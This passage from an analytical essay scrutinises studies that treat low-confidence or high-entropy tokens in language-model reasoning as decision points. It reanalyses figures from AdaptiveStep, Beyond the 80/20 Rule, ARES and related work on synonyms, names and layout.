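| Math formulas | 3.85 | 21.03 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Conjunctions | 20.51 | 29.00 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Verbs | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nouns, including names | 15.38 | 11.01 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Line breaks | 3.85 | 2.70 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| "Symbolic reasoning" | 15.39 | 6.79 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
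| Determiners | 7.69 | 2.64 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Punctuation | 26.92 | 4.61 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Math formulas stand out, and the excess is the same in both sets, but its exact value is uncertain. All the shares in the first column are whole multiples of 1/78, which suggests that Liu and colleagues rounded the counts to the nearest million before dividing. If so, the true count behind three million formula tokens could be between 2.5 and 3.5 million, and the enrichment between 4.7 and 6.6.

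A bigger problem is that the line between formulas and "symbolic reasoning" is unclear, since the sample sentence for symbolic reasoning also includes a sum, 3 + 3 = 6. Formulas are heavily enriched and symbolic reasoning has an enrichment well below 1, so these results depend a lot on how tokens were divided between the two categories. Their combined enrichment is only 1.4.

An uncertain token in a formula isn't necessarily a decision either. One of the paper's samples is the equation x + 4x − 10 = 25, which could begin with 4x and mean the same thing. About nine in ten formula tokens are above the confidence threshold, so AdaptiveStep doesn't cut the solutions at most of the mathematics.

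Conjunctions make up 29% of low-confidence tokens, the largest share of any category, and Liu and colleagues infer that "continuous or transitional thinking" is particularly hard for the model. But conjunctions also make up a fifth of all tokens, so they are only slightly overrepresented, and in the Llama solutions the difference nearly disappears. A fifth is also a lot for words like "and" and "so". The eight categories add up to 100% but don't include prepositions, pronouns or adverbs, so many of these words were probably counted as conjunctions.

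Nouns are less common among low-confidence tokens than expected by chance. This doesn't rule out names as a cause of low confidence, because the model only has to copy the names given in a word problem.

In arguing against rule-based steps, Liu and colleagues stress that only 2.7% of low-confidence tokens are line breaks, but line breaks make up only 3.85% of all tokens. In the Llama solutions, line breaks are 2.7 times as common among low-confidence tokens as among all tokens, whereas the argument requires them to be less common. Uncertainty may also come immediately after a line break, when the model has to start a new sentence. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025), which proposes a later method for dividing up solutions, assumes that the first token of a step has the highest entropy. If so, a cut at the line break and a cut at the uncertain token could be one token apart.

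The categories also leave a gap, since they cover all of the tokens but only 83% of the low-confidence ones in the Mistral solutions. Liu and colleagues mention that some cuts fall in the middle of words, and that they kept these cuts in the hope of making the reward model more versatile. The second half of a word is hard to see as a decision point in any of the three senses.

### Do comments in code show planning?

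Liu and colleagues report that comments, the plain-English notes programmers write alongside their code, contain 80% of the low-confidence tokens but only 19% of all tokens. That would make low-confidence tokens about four times as common in comments as they are overall. On their poster, they repeat the 19% figure and conclude that planning is more challenging for the model than writing code.

AdaptiveStep's appendix gives different numbers, with comments making up 19.98% of lines and 73.85% of tokens. Since 80.05% is a share of low-confidence tokens, it should be compared with comments' share of all tokens, which gives an enrichment of 80.05/73.85, or 1.08. On these figures, comments have about as many low-confidence tokens as their length would predict.

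But the appendix may itself contain a mistake. Its counts imply about 3 tokens per line of code and about 40 per line of comment, which is odd for Python programs. If someone swapped the two token counts, comments would make up 26% of the tokens and the enrichment would be about 3. Comments therefore have either almost no excess of uncertain tokens or a large one, depending on which figures are right.

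Liu and colleagues also report that 91% of the low-confidence samples in comments come from comments that plan the following lines, and 9% from comments that explain earlier lines. But programmers usually put a comment above the code it describes, so we can't tell whether 91% is high without knowing what share of all comments plan the following lines.

Within the code itself, "if" and "else" statements make up 0.64% of all tokens but 3.51% of the low-confidence tokens, so their share is 5.5 times as high among low-confidence tokens. This ratio, or enrichment, is 2.8 for loops and 12 for Boolean operators such as "and". Liu and colleagues take these figures as signs of "logical decision points". However, 78% of the tokens they counted are spaces, which the model almost always predicts with high confidence. As a result, non-space tokens as a whole have an enrichment of 4.4. Boolean operators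 are well above that average, "if" and "else" are slightly above it, and loops are below it.

### Scores at random positions

One experiment comes close to a proper control. Liu and colleagues used the reward models to select one of 64 solutions to each problem, scoring the solutions first at low-confidence tokens and then at five random positions. The Llama-based model picked a correct solution for 90.45% of the problems using low-confidence tokens and 90.22% using random positions. The Mistral-based model did better with random positions, at 86.96% against 85.82%. These accuracies are consistent with GSM8K's test set of 1,319 problems, where the differences would be about 3 problems in favor of low-confidence tokens for the Llama-based model and 15 in favor of random positions for the Mistral-based model.

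Liu and colleagues present this as a strength, arguing that their reward models can judge a solution at any point because their training included so many kinds of cut. They may be right, but scores taken at low-confidence tokens were no more useful than scores taken anywhere, and one would expect them to be more useful if those tokens were where solutions succeed or fail. The rival models' scores also depended only a little on position. When Liu and colleagues moved the scoring from line breaks to random positions, Math-Shepherd fell from 86.50% to 86.20% and ER-PRM from 88.70% to 87.71%.

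This comparison is limited because it varies only where a finished reward model gives its scores. All of AdaptiveStep's reward models were trained on low-confidence cuts, so the benefit might come from the training. When AdaptiveStep's Llama-based model and ER-PRM both score at random positions, the Llama-based model still wins by 2.5 points. Something about its training helped, possibly the placement of the cuts, the solutions, the labels or some mixture.

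To test whether cutting at low-confidence tokens helps, one would train a second reward model on the same solutions, with the same number of cuts at random places and eight rollouts from each. If the two models performed equally well, the low-confidence cuts would have no special value, even for training. The February 2025 preprint compares AdaptiveStep only with reward models that differ from it in several ways.

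### Can a cut be useful without marking a decision?

A defender of AdaptiveStep could reply that a process reward model needs places to check a solution, and a place can be good for checking even if nothing important happens there. In the solution about Janet's lessons, suppose that some rollouts from just after the "5" reach the correct answer, but none from "music" do. The labels would then change from 1 to 0, and the reward model would learn that something went wrong between the two cuts, where the solution added 120 and 140.

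Cuts at regular intervals could also enclose it, so accepting this defence means giving up the idea that low confidence is special. A cut may also be a poor boundary between steps. *TRACES* (2026) reports that entropy-based methods often divide a step between equations, and *Believe Your Model* (2026) imposes a minimum length because cutting only at high-entropy tokens made the steps too short. *PDCR* (2026) describes AdaptiveStep as aiming to find true decision points, but uses simple text rules for its own steps.

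Guided decoding offers a better reason to prefer uncertain positions. A reward model can improve a solution only if it has a reasonable alternative to choose, and where one token has nearly all the probability, the other candidates are mostly bad. Intervening at low-confidence tokens may therefore be an efficient use of computation even if most of the interventions only change the wording. Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, but they didn't measure how often the alternatives lead to a different line of reasoning.

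## Which tokens have high entropy, and how many mark a turn in the reasoning?

AdaptiveStep's counts describe solutions of about 200 tokens, but reasoning models write far longer chains. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues studied one such model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-8B. They sampled its answers to the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, at a temperature of 1, and calculated the entropy at each of over a million tokens. The fifth of tokens with the highest entropy exceeded 0.672 nats, which they used as the threshold for "forking tokens".

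A 60 to 40 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.673 nats, just above the threshold of 0.672. A position can also pass the threshold when one token is far more likely than any other. If the top token has a probability of 0.87 and thirteen others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.72. Some "forks" may therefore be positions where the model would produce the same token almost nine times out of ten.

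### Connectives at the top, word endings at the bottom

Wang, Yu and colleagues took every token that occurred more than 100 times and averaged its entropy over all its appearances. They then listed the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest.

The top list includes words that connect parts of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because". It also includes words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The bottom list consists mostly of word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. (AdaptiveStep found formulas overrepresented among uncertain tokens, but with other models and a different measure, and the start of a formula can be uncertain even if the rest is not.)

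This is the main evidence for calling high-entropy tokens forks, and it is suggestive, since a model that writes "suppose" has usually just picked something to suppose. But the claim is about positions, and the lists rank words without showing what share of the high-entropy positions they fill. A fifth of a million tokens is 200,000 positions. A hundred words that each occur just over 100 times would fill about 10,000 of them, or 5%. The connectives are surely more common than that minimum, but we can't tell from the ranking what most of the 200,000 positions are like. Wang, Yu and colleagues say that tokens between the two extremes mix connecting and continuing to varying degrees, yet their threshold labels the whole top fifth as forks. The cutoff of 100 appearances also excludes rare words and names, however uncertain the model was about them.

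The high averages may also come from interchangeable openers such as "so" and "thus". Telling these from real choices would require rollouts, which Wang, Yu and colleagues didn't run for individual tokens. They note that earlier researchers judged a token's importance by its effect on correctness, and they propose entropy as a criterion that may more accurately reflect how the model works.

### Two temperatures in one solution

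They did test the uncertain tokens as a group. While the model answered AIME problems, they used one temperature at positions with entropy above the 0.672 threshold and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature while keeping the other at 1.

Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the confident ones. Raising it moderately at the uncertain positions improved accuracy, while raising it at the confident positions did much worse and could turn the output into nonsense. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the uncertain tokens act as forks, which need high entropy to branch in different directions.

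Much of this pattern would appear even if there were no forks. Suppose a word ending has a probability of 0.999, and a thousand wrong tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the wrong tokens' combined probability rises to about 9%. Four fifths of all tokens are in the confident group, so a long solution would soon fill with misspelled words and broken formulas. Lowering the temperature at such a position does almost nothing, because the probability can only rise from 0.999 to nearly 1. It has more effect at an uncertain position, where a temperature of 0.5 changes a 60 to 40 split to 69 to 31.

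Reducing the randomness at uncertain positions made the answers worse, and this result does need another explanation. It suggests that what the model samples at these positions affects its success, at least when they all change together. The word lists couldn't show this because they don't measure outcomes. But the experiment doesn't show how many of the positions matter. It changes the temperature at about 200 of every 1,000 tokens. If ten of those are decisions and the other 190 are choices of wording, accuracy could fall just as it would if all 200 were decisions. The drop might even come from the wording, for example if a model that nearly always picks its most probable phrase starts to repeat itself.

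### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The best-known result in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* comes from comparing two ways to train a model. One updates the model on every token, as usual, and the other uses only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 each way on about 17,000 maths problems, using DAPO, a method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They then sampled 16 answers to every test problem. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training.

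| Model | Tokens used in the update | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six maths tests (%) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | All | 55.83 | 45.63 | 66.59 | 5,849 |
| 32B | Top 20% | 63.54 | 56.67 | 70.69 | 7,227 |
| 14B | All | 45.21 | 38.13 | 61.40 | 4,752 |
| 14B | Top 20% | 50.42 | 42.92 | 64.39 | 7,628 |
| 8B | All | 33.33 | 25.42 | 53.71 | 4,022 |
| 8B | Top 20% | 34.58 | 26.25 | 54.23 | 5,508 |

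The largest model, with 32B parameters, gained the most. Its 11-point gain on AIME 2025 equals about three more of the 30 problems. When trained on the uncertain tokens, it also did better on programming problems, although its training data was mostly mathematics. When the 8B model instead learned only from the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its performance fell substantially.

Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works mainly by improving the tokens that decide the direction of the reasoning. The scores support the first half of this, that most of the useful training signal is at uncertain tokens. But there is a mathematical reason to expect that whether or not the tokens decide anything. Training makes a sampled token more or less probable by adjusting its raw score $z_i$, and at a temperature of 1 the effect on its log-probability is

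$$\frac{\partial \ln p_i}{\partial z_i} = 1 - p_i$$

A sampled token's contribution to the update scales with one minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 500 times as much as one with a probability of 0.999 (0.5 versus 0.001). About half of the tokens in the sample had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and these would contribute almost nothing on nearly every draw. Training only on the confident tokens therefore gives the model little to learn from, even if some of those tokens are important.

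This doesn't explain why leaving out the confident tokens helped the larger models. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that it keeps the model exploring varied solutions during training. In their runs, average entropy stayed higher with the top 20% than with the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens. Solutions can vary in wording as well as method, so this explanation could hold even if most of the selected tokens weren't decisions. Solutions also became longer, by 24% for the 32B model and 61% for the 14B model, which gave the models more room to check their work. Length alone can't account for the scores, because the 8B model's solutions grew by 37% with almost no improvement.

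The 8B model performed about equally well when trained on the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens by entropy, and the larger models did only slightly worse when the share dropped from 20% to 10%. These results are therefore not evidence that the boundary between decisions and other tokens lies at 20%.

These runs did not include a control trained on a random fifth of the tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, ran that comparison on the 8B base model, with different training problems and stricter marking. The model averaged 34.39% on four maths tests after training on all tokens, 34.35% after training on high-entropy tokens only, and 33.70% after training on a random 20%. Repeated runs varied by about a point, so the three scores are nearly indistinguishable.

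At this size, the two studies agree that a model can learn about as much from its uncertain tokens as from all of them. But it can also learn nearly as much from a random fifth. On AIME, where Wang, Yu and colleagues saw their largest gains, Li, Wu and colleagues' model scored only 1.84% after training on high-entropy tokens, against 5.83% for all tokens and 8.12% for the random fifth. On the easier MATH problems, however, the high-entropy run scored highest of the three. The AIME scores are so low that they may be weak evidence about stronger models, and the control doesn't include the 32B model, where the original gain was largest.

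Wang, Yu and colleagues also found that training hardly changed which positions were uncertain. They took solutions from the trained 14B model and marked the 20% of positions where the trained model was most uncertain, then did the same using the base model's uncertainty. The two selections overlapped by 86.67%, whereas unrelated selections would overlap by 20%. They attribute the overlap to the base model's training text and the need to write fluently. If so, high entropy marks places where ordinary mathematical writing can continue in several ways, whether or not the reasoning turns there.

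### How many uncertain tokens belong to a plan?

We can use the list of planning phrases in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning* to count how many high-entropy tokens mark a turn in the reasoning, because Wang, Xu and colleagues compiled it without using entropy. They used a language model to convert each candidate phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for phrases with similar meanings, and grouped the phrases by these lists. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

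This choice is based on the idea that a planning phrase like "the key insight is" can be reused in a solution to any problem, while a step like "add 5 to both sides" fits only a few problems.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then compared the planning tokens with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy, a wider group than the 20% in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. Most planning tokens were in this group, but they made up less than 10% of it.

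The two findings fit together because planning tokens are rare. The following invented count for 1,000 tokens is consistent with both:

| | High entropy | Lower entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tokens | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Other tokens | 274 | 686 | 960 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

High entropy catches 26 of the 40 planning tokens, a recall of 65%. But the 26 are mixed with 274 other tokens, so the precision is 26/300, or 8.7%. The same numbers follow from a general relationship:

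$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{share of tokens flagged}} = \frac{0.65 \times 0.04}{0.30} = 0.087$$

Next-token confidence is usually low at planning phrases, but most low-confidence tokens occur elsewhere.

Planning tokens are rare, which limits precision here too. Of every 1,000 tokens, 300 count as high-entropy, and fewer than 30 of those are planning tokens. These make up more than half of all planning tokens, so there are fewer than 60 planning tokens per 1,000. Any marker that flags 300 tokens would therefore have a precision below 20%, even if it caught every planning token. A stricter threshold might be more precise, but Wang, Xu and colleagues report the overlap only for the top 30%.

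Given a recall above 50%, planning tokens are still at least 1.7 times as common among high-entropy tokens as among all tokens. With perfect recall, they would be 3.3 times as common.

Both numbers also depend on what counts as a planning token. Although the procedure extracts phrases of three to five tokens, the printed list includes single words such as "but", "so", "now" and "next", which often only join two sentences. Counting them makes the share of planning tokens look larger. The list also can't contain every way of announcing a plan, and the missing phrases make the share look smaller. Wang, Xu and colleagues checked the list by deleting 30% of it at random, which left their curves for the variety of plans during training essentially unchanged. That check doesn't show how a better list would change the share below 10%.

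The rule also counts every token inside a phrase. Once a model has written "let's try a different", it can predict "approach" or "angle" fairly easily. Any decision it made came near the beginning of the phrase. This would explain why many planning tokens aren't uncertain, and recall for the start of a plan could be higher than recall for all planning tokens.

Fewer than a tenth of the uncertain tokens were planning tokens, even though the most uncertain words are connectives and the planning list contains many of the same words, including "wait", "however", "thus" and "since". The most likely explanation is that the connectives have high average entropy but are a small part of all the uncertain positions, which a ranking of words by entropy does not show. This is an inference, because the two studies used different models and thresholds.

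Wang, Xu and colleagues say that many of the remaining high-entropy tokens may be variations in phrasing or calculation that don't change the overall plan. They give an example but don't test whether replacing the tokens changes the answer. A calculation can matter a great deal without being part of a plan, as the number of people at Ana's table does. Their figure therefore limits how many uncertain tokens are decision points by role, but not how many are by outcome.

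They also measured the variety of plans by calculating the entropy of how often each planning phrase occurred across many solutions. During training, this measure, which they call semantic entropy, rose steadily in Qwen3-4B-Instruct while average token entropy stayed almost flat. A model can use more kinds of plan with the same confidence in each next token, because it uses different plans for different problems. Average token entropy is also a poor guide to planning because execution tokens greatly outnumber planning tokens. When Wang, Xu and colleagues rewarded another model for higher entropy at every token, its accuracy stopped improving and its solutions became much longer.

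### When "but" is almost certain

A turn in the reasoning can also occur at a low-entropy token. *ARES*, which studies models that take both images and text, notes that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they introduce an important change. This is compatible with the high average entropy of "however" in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, because a word with a high average can still be predictable in some places. For example, after "At first glance, the answer seems to be 12," a model may assign "but" a probability close to 1 because the opening words suggest a contrast. The words after "but" may be harder to predict.

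*ARES* therefore averages the entropy over a window of $w$ tokens that begins at the position in question:

$$\bar H_{t:w} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+w-1} H_\tau$$

Suppose "but" has an entropy of 0.1 nats and the next three tokens have 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9. The average over the four tokens is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.672 would flag "but" despite its low entropy. Now suppose the model's probability is spread over several synonyms, with an entropy of 2 nats, and the next three tokens have 0.05 each. Averaging lowers the value to 0.54, so the threshold no longer flags the synonym.

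The comparison in *ARES* uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a precision of 8.7% and a recall of 65% give an F1 of 0.15. *ARES* reports that windows of tokens had consistently higher F1 scores than single tokens at detecting "reasoning-critical" tokens, and that windows of four to eight tokens worked best. Windows of 16 or 32 tokens included too many high-confidence tokens, which weakened the signal.

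It's hard to tell how much better the windows were, because the scores are plotted as curves without printed values. A more serious problem is that the discussion of the scores doesn't explain who or what labeled tokens as reasoning-critical. An appendix describes a list of reasoning words used for a related purpose. A GPT model classified candidate words for that list, keeping "but", "however", "therefore" and "thus" and discarding digits and single letters. If the labels came from this list, the F1 score measures how well entropy finds certain words, not how well it finds the places where the reasoning changes. If the labels depended on entropy, the comparison would be partly circular.

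The appendix also defines a high-entropy token as one that is both on the word list and among the most uncertain 5%. Adding the word list implies that entropy alone selects too many other tokens. But a low-entropy "but" is still excluded, since a token must pass both tests. The training algorithm printed in *ARES* counts windows above the threshold and doesn't include the word filter.

Using a window of tokens filters out isolated uncertain tokens, which helps if synonyms are a common cause of them. But it doesn't separate decisions from longer stretches where the wording can vary freely. When a model invents an example with a shopkeeper, a street and a kind of fruit, several tokens in a row may be uncertain although none affects the arithmetic. The method also needs the next few tokens before it can score a position, so a program can't use it to intervene as the model picks the token at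 that position.

*ARES* also reports that correct solutions contained fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. Correct solutions were likewise shorter on easy problems and longer on hard ones, and a longer solution has more places where the model can be uncertain. The number of high-entropy tokens therefore partly reflects the solution's length, and doesn't show whether the extra tokens included better choices.

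### What the model draws on

Uncertainty about the next token is also different from how much of the earlier text the model uses to predict it. In a language model, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so one can calculate their entropy just as for a next-token distribution. Li, Wu and colleagues averaged the weights within one layer and divided the resulting entropy by its maximum, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The score is low when the model attends mostly to a few earlier tokens and high when it spreads its attention over many.

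Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and next-token entropy was −0.19, so in a linear fit one would account for less than 4% of the variation in the other. All four combinations of high and low values therefore occur. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the two combinations in which one measure is high and the other is low. The table's examples of the other two are invented.

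| | Attention on a few earlier tokens | Attention spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain next token | An operation that depends on a few premises | A new approach after a long failed attempt |
| Confident next token | A number copied from the line above | A predictable transition that draws on many earlier steps |

The lower right cell does not fit easily with the view that confident tokens only complete what the model has already started. A "therefore" near the end of a proof brings the argument together, but it may be easy to predict from the previous twenty lines, and a search for high-entropy tokens would then miss it. The upper left cell fits the choice between "Multiplying" and "Adding" in the dumpling problem, where the model needs only the number of people and the number of dumplings each.

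Attention entropy isn't a measure of decisions either. Li, Wu and colleagues explicitly don't treat it as a measure of a token's importance, and attending to many earlier tokens doesn't show that a different next token would have changed the answer. It does separate tokens that affect training differently, a split that output entropy alone would not have revealed. Learning only from the 20% of tokens with the most concentrated attention was stable but gave a lower average score, 31.72%. Learning only from the 20% with the most diffuse attention failed in five of eight runs, in which solutions became too short, changed length erratically or stopped making sense. The other three runs scored 12.31% on AIME, about twice the score for all tokens, but counting only the successful runs overstates how well the method works.

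### Before and after a paragraph break

Two findings about line breaks seem to conflict. In AdaptiveStep's Mistral solutions, line breaks were less common among low-confidence tokens than among all tokens. In a 2026 study, however, positions just after a paragraph break made up 2–3% of all positions but 18–35% of the most uncertain 5%.

The two results concern different predictions. After writing "There are 5 people at the table.", the model first predicts whether a break comes next. It may give the break a probability near 1, because the sentence is finished and solutions usually start a new line there. It then predicts the first word of the next paragraph, which could be "Multiplying", "So", "Each" or "Now". Entropy is low at the break and high at the token after it, so we can infer little about the second from the first.

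This distinction is easy to lose in practice because the model predicts each token from the text before it. A program that stores the uncertainty about the next word under the token just written would mislabel the break itself as uncertain.

Many paragraphs begin with a connective, so the concentration of uncertainty after paragraph breaks fits the finding in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that connectives are prominent among high-entropy tokens. It also fits the idea that a model chooses its next move between paragraphs. But in the 2026 study, the only evidence that these positions are forks is their entropy, because the study didn't include a comparison of rollouts from the likely first words.

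## What makes a model unsure of a word when nothing is being decided?

A word, like a paragraph, can begin in many ways. Most language models read text as tokens from a fixed list, but *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads bytes. In English, a byte is a single letter, space or punctuation mark. Running a large network on every byte would take a lot of computation, so a small model first computes the entropy of its prediction for each next byte. A new group of bytes starts where the entropy exceeds a threshold, and the large network runs once per group.

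Pagnoni and colleagues plot these entropies for a sentence that ends with "George R.R. Martin". The entropy is above the threshold at the "G" and the "e", then stays below it for the rest of the name. They explain that the end of a word is usually easier to predict than the first word of a new sentence. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts Alibaba's Qwen models to Kazakh, describes the same pattern, with high entropy at the beginnings of words and at rare characters, and low entropy in predictable suffixes.

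AdaptiveStep splits solutions by almost the same rule, but Pagnoni and colleagues' method relies on a much weaker assumption. It only has to find the places where prediction is hard, so that the large network can use its computation there. They report matching Llama 3's performance with up to 50% less computation at inference, and that result doesn't require the "G" of "George" to be a decision point.

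Models are also unsure of the first words of reasoning steps. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the larger number of possible continuations. This makes it harder to test whether planning lowers confidence, because a model usually announces a plan near the start of a sentence, where its confidence would tend to be low anyway. A fair test would compare the model's confidence in the first words of sentences that announce a plan with its confidence in the first words of those that don't.

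### Names in several pieces

Take the shopkeeper whose name a model picks from fifty equally likely ones. A name often takes up several tokens, and the chain rule gives its total entropy as a sum over them:

$$H(\text{name}) = H(X_1) + H(X_2 \mid X_1) + H(X_3 \mid X_1, X_2) + \dots$$

When 50 names are equally likely, the total uncertainty is $\ln 50$, or 3.91 nats, however the names divide into tokens. If each name begins with a different token, the first token has all 3.91 nats and the later tokens have none. If the names share ten first tokens, with five names to each, the first token has 2.30 nats and the second has 1.61.

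The chain rule fixes only the total uncertainty across a name's tokens. Most of it usually falls on the first token, because the beginning of a name rules out nearly all the alternatives. Pagnoni and colleagues use the question of who composed *The Magic Flute* as an example. The letters after the "M" of "Mozart" are much easier to predict than the "M" itself, because few plausible answers begin with "M".

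Counting uncertain tokens by type can hide how unsure the model was when it chose a name. Suppose an invented name has four tokens and appears fifteen times in a long chain. If the model is completely unsure of the first token of the first mention but confident of every name token after that, only one of the 60 name tokens is uncertain. That is 1.7%, below the 2% of all tokens that AdaptiveStep flags, so names would look like tokens the model is more confident about than average.

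### Rare words and larger models

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A rare word can have high surprisal whether or not the model was uncertain.

A word may have a low probability because the model was unsure or because it strongly expected another word. Suppose that after "Once upon a", a model gives "time" a probability of 0.97 and "midnight" only 0.01. In Poe's poem *The Raven*, the next word is "midnight", so its surprisal is 4.6 nats even though the entropy of the model's prediction is low.

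When a model samples its own text at a temperature of 1, its average surprisal equals its average entropy over many draws. The two averages can differ on text that people wrote, which most research on word frequency uses.

Some of this research began as an attempt to explain why surprisal from larger language models predicts how long people spend on each word less well than surprisal from smaller ones. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) looked for the words responsible, using stories and newspaper editorials and models with up to 66 billion parameters. Names stood out because the larger models gave them much lower surprisal than the smaller ones did, while people still slowed down for them.

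For other nouns and for adjectives, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model's, so the largest model gave these words roughly four times the probability. For modal verbs such as "could" and "must", the difference was less than 1 bit.

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) sorted words into five groups by frequency. The gap between small and large models was widest for the rarest group. They also followed the Pythia family of models through training. In the first 256 of 143,000 steps, models of every size mainly learned to predict frequent tokens. They learned rarer words later, and from step 2,000 the larger models began to do better than the smaller ones.

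These results suggest that much of a small model's uncertainty about rare words comes from a lack of learning, which more training and more parameters can reduce. Larger models improve less on modals than on rare words. As models grow, names and rare words should therefore make up a smaller share of the uncertain tokens, and connecting words a larger share. That would fit the prominence of connectives in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. But this is an extrapolation, since the models in these two studies date from 2019 to 2023 and were predicting other people's prose, not writing chains of thought.

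The advantage of larger models also doesn't extend to invented names. Oh and Schuler explain this advantage partly by the links between the parts of a name, since "Presley" is easy to predict after "Elvis". Those links help more with the second word of a name than the first. Oh and Schuler also excluded the names of fictional characters from the stories they studied. A larger model may know more about Elvis Presley, but an invented shopkeeper has no correct name for it to learn.

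A rare word isn't always hard to predict. "Hypotenuse" is uncommon in ordinary English, but a model should predict it easily after "The longest side of a right triangle is called the". Oh and colleagues tested how much such predictions depend on context by limiting the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. The surprisal of the rarest words rose as the context shrank, and it rose more for the larger models. A word's overall frequency is therefore only a rough guide to how uncertain a model is when it writes that word.

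### Several words for one thing

A model can have low confidence in the next word because several wordings of the same answer share the probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and found that it distorts multiple-choice tests. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". But a model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of it goes to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. The correct option may then score below a wrong one such as "Puddle".

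Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer is some kind of bath and gives "puddle" the other 10%. If the model has only one word for a bath, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If three equally likely words share the 90%, the entropy rises to 1.31 nats and the top probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3. A threshold of 0.672 nats would then flag the position, even though the model is as sure of its answer as before.

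If ten equally likely words for a bath each have a probability of 0.09, "puddle", at 0.10, becomes the most probable word. Sampling would still produce a word for a bath nine times out of ten, but greedy decoding would write "puddle". A split between synonyms is therefore harmless under sampling but can change the answer under greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the most populous nation in North America. It ranked "USA" above "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" first.

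Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to put an upper limit on how often synonyms could change which option is most probable. Synonyms of the listed options can have at most the probability left over from the options themselves. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be ahead. But if "whirlpool bath" had 0.45 and "puddle" 0.35, the remaining 0.20 could change the result.

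Wiegreffe and colleagues then listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, so the prompt showed which wording to use. For models trained to follow instructions, competition between synonyms could then have affected at most 5% of the predictions on any of their three question sets. This competition may also shrink within a chain of thought, where a model that has written "bathtub" once may be more likely to write it again, but their experiments didn't cover long texts.

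They also found that accuracy sometimes fell when the models put more probability on the listed options. It fell substantially for GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, two models without instruction training, which became surer of the wording but answered fewer questions correctly.

### Order and layout

True statements can often come in any order. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is writing a biography and could next give either the year a person graduated or the subject they studied. The paper distinguishes this uncertainty about which fact to give next from uncertainty about wording, such as "art" or "painting", and from uncertainty about the fact itself, such as whether the subject was painting, acting or sculpture. Only the last kind suggests that the text may be false.

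A model might begin a maths solution by listing three given facts. If all orders are equally likely and each fact starts with a different token, the entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, at the start of the first fact, 0.69 nats at the second and 0 at the third. The first two exceed the 0.672 threshold, so the list gives two false alarms even though the order of the facts doesn't matter. Order can matter elsewhere, though. If a proof has two cases and the model tends to leave out the second one, which case it does first may affect whether the proof is complete.

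Layout is another source of uncertainty. Holtzman and colleagues note that two strings may compete for probability even when they differ only in capitalization. A model may likewise split probability between "5 × 3" and "5 * 3", or between a comma and a full stop. The data that Liu and colleagues collected for AdaptiveStep suggest that this uncertainty varies greatly between models. Line breaks and punctuation make up 31% of all tokens in both the Mistral and the Llama solutions, but 7% of the low-confidence tokens in the Mistral solutions and 22% in the Llama ones. The two models probably differ in how consistently they format text. It seems less likely that Llama makes three times as large a share of its decisions at line breaks and punctuation marks.

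### Ignorance or variety?

In the causes so far, a model sometimes spreads its probability because the language offers several good continuations, and sometimes because it hasn't learned which one is right. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) traces the variety in human responses to three stages: how someone interprets a prompt, what they want to say in reply and how they word it. Its example for the first stage is "I have a date", where "date" could mean a fruit, an appointment or a day. Variation in wording is often harmless, but the interpretation of an ambiguous maths problem can determine the answer.

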